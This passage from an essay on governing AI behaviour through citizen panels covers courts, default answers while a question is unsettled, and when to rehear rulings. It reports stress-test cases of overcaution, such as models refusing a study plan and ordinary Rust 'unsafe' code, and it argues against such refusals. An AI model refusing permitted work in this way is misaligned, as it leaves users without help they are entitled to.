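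A harder problem is that courts wait for someone to sue. A rejected applicant sees one refusal and cannot know that the model approved similar people elsewhere. The court would need a systematic search, such as a stress test or an audit, to find violations that no individual can see. Judges would also make the rulings. Abiri expects public debate to influence the judges, but a minipublic seems at least as well placed to decide how much honesty toward a board matters.

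An article excerpted by The Living Library proposes that AI labs instead build internal courts, whose rulings would grow into a "synthetic common law". These courts would be faster to set up, but *Public Constitutional AI* criticizes the Oversight Board because its authority comes from a company rather than a self-governing community, and that objection applies even more strongly to a court inside an AI lab.

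### What a model should do in the meantime

A user with an unsettled request needs a reply now, and refusing while the question is open can also do harm. In the stress test, Claude 4 Opus refused to give someone a study plan for synthetic biology, and several larger models refused to write code with Rust's "unsafe" feature, a standard part of that programming language. Refusing to help the parent outside the bathroom could do far more harm than refusing to write code.

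The right default depends on whether wrongly answering or wrongly refusing would do more harm. Let *p* be the probability that a panel would want the model to answer, *A* the harm of answering wrongly and *R* the harm of refusing wrongly. Answering has the lower expected harm if *p* × *R* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, that is, if *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). If a wrong refusal would be 50 times as bad as a wrong answer, the model should answer even if *p* is only 2%. If a wrong answer would be nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, it should answer only if *p* is above 90%. These estimates will be rough, and predictions of panels have been poor, but a developer who uses the formula will at least not treat every doubt as a reason to refuse.

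Often the model has a better option than either. It can tell the parent to call emergency services and also explain how to open the door. An agent can hold a reservation without paying the deposit, then ask. When a user in the stress test wanted to make weapons for self-defense, every OpenAI model refused to explain how to build a gun, but some suggested safer ways to stay protected while others offered no alternative. The judges found all of these responses compliant, so the more useful ones rated no higher under the Spec.

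Whatever the model does, the developer should record the case and propose it for a future panel. The developer shouldn't store the provisional answer as a precedent, just as it shouldn't store a predicted ruling as one.

### When to rehear old rulings

Old rulings can become unsettled. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic methods for deciding how AI should behave. *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that many teams found that public opinion changed frequently, "even day-to-day". One team found that 85% of participants, on average, supported a clause calling for regular updates to the policy they had chosen.

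Sudden changes in opinion are a poor reason to deliberate a case again. Some of the change may be chance, since two random samples of 100 people from an evenly divided public can easily differ by 14 points when nobody has changed their mind. Detecting a real ten-point shift 80% of the time takes about 390 people in each round. If opinions do change that quickly, people may not have thought much about the question, and deliberation is supposed to help with that. OpenAI suggests that a process should be thorough enough to capture deeper values that are hard to change, and sensitive or frequent enough to detect meaningful shifts.

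A change in the facts is a better reason to revisit a ruling. For example, a panel might have preferred refusals because models invented court cases, and models might since have stopped doing that. Other good reasons are that someone has noticed a factor the panel never considered, or that two rulings conflict. The Oversight Board's charter lets a majority of its members send a panel's decision to a new panel, but only before publication.

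Putting close questions to a new panel also causes errors. If 55% of the public favors an answer, two random panels of 100 will reach opposite majorities about 22% of the time. A new panel should therefore need more than a bare majority to overrule an old one, or users will see the model's behavior flip by chance.

Regular review also limits how many rulings a developer can keep current. Suppose panels make 800 rulings a year, in ten sittings of 80. If every ruling needs rehearing after two years, the collection can't exceed 1,600, because at that size the panels spend all their time on old cases. Under the earlier assumptions about how often each type of situation comes up, 1,600 well-chosen rulings would settle about 55% of use. If only a quarter of rulings need review every two years and the rest can wait ten, the limit rises to 4,000 rulings, which would settle about 62% of use.
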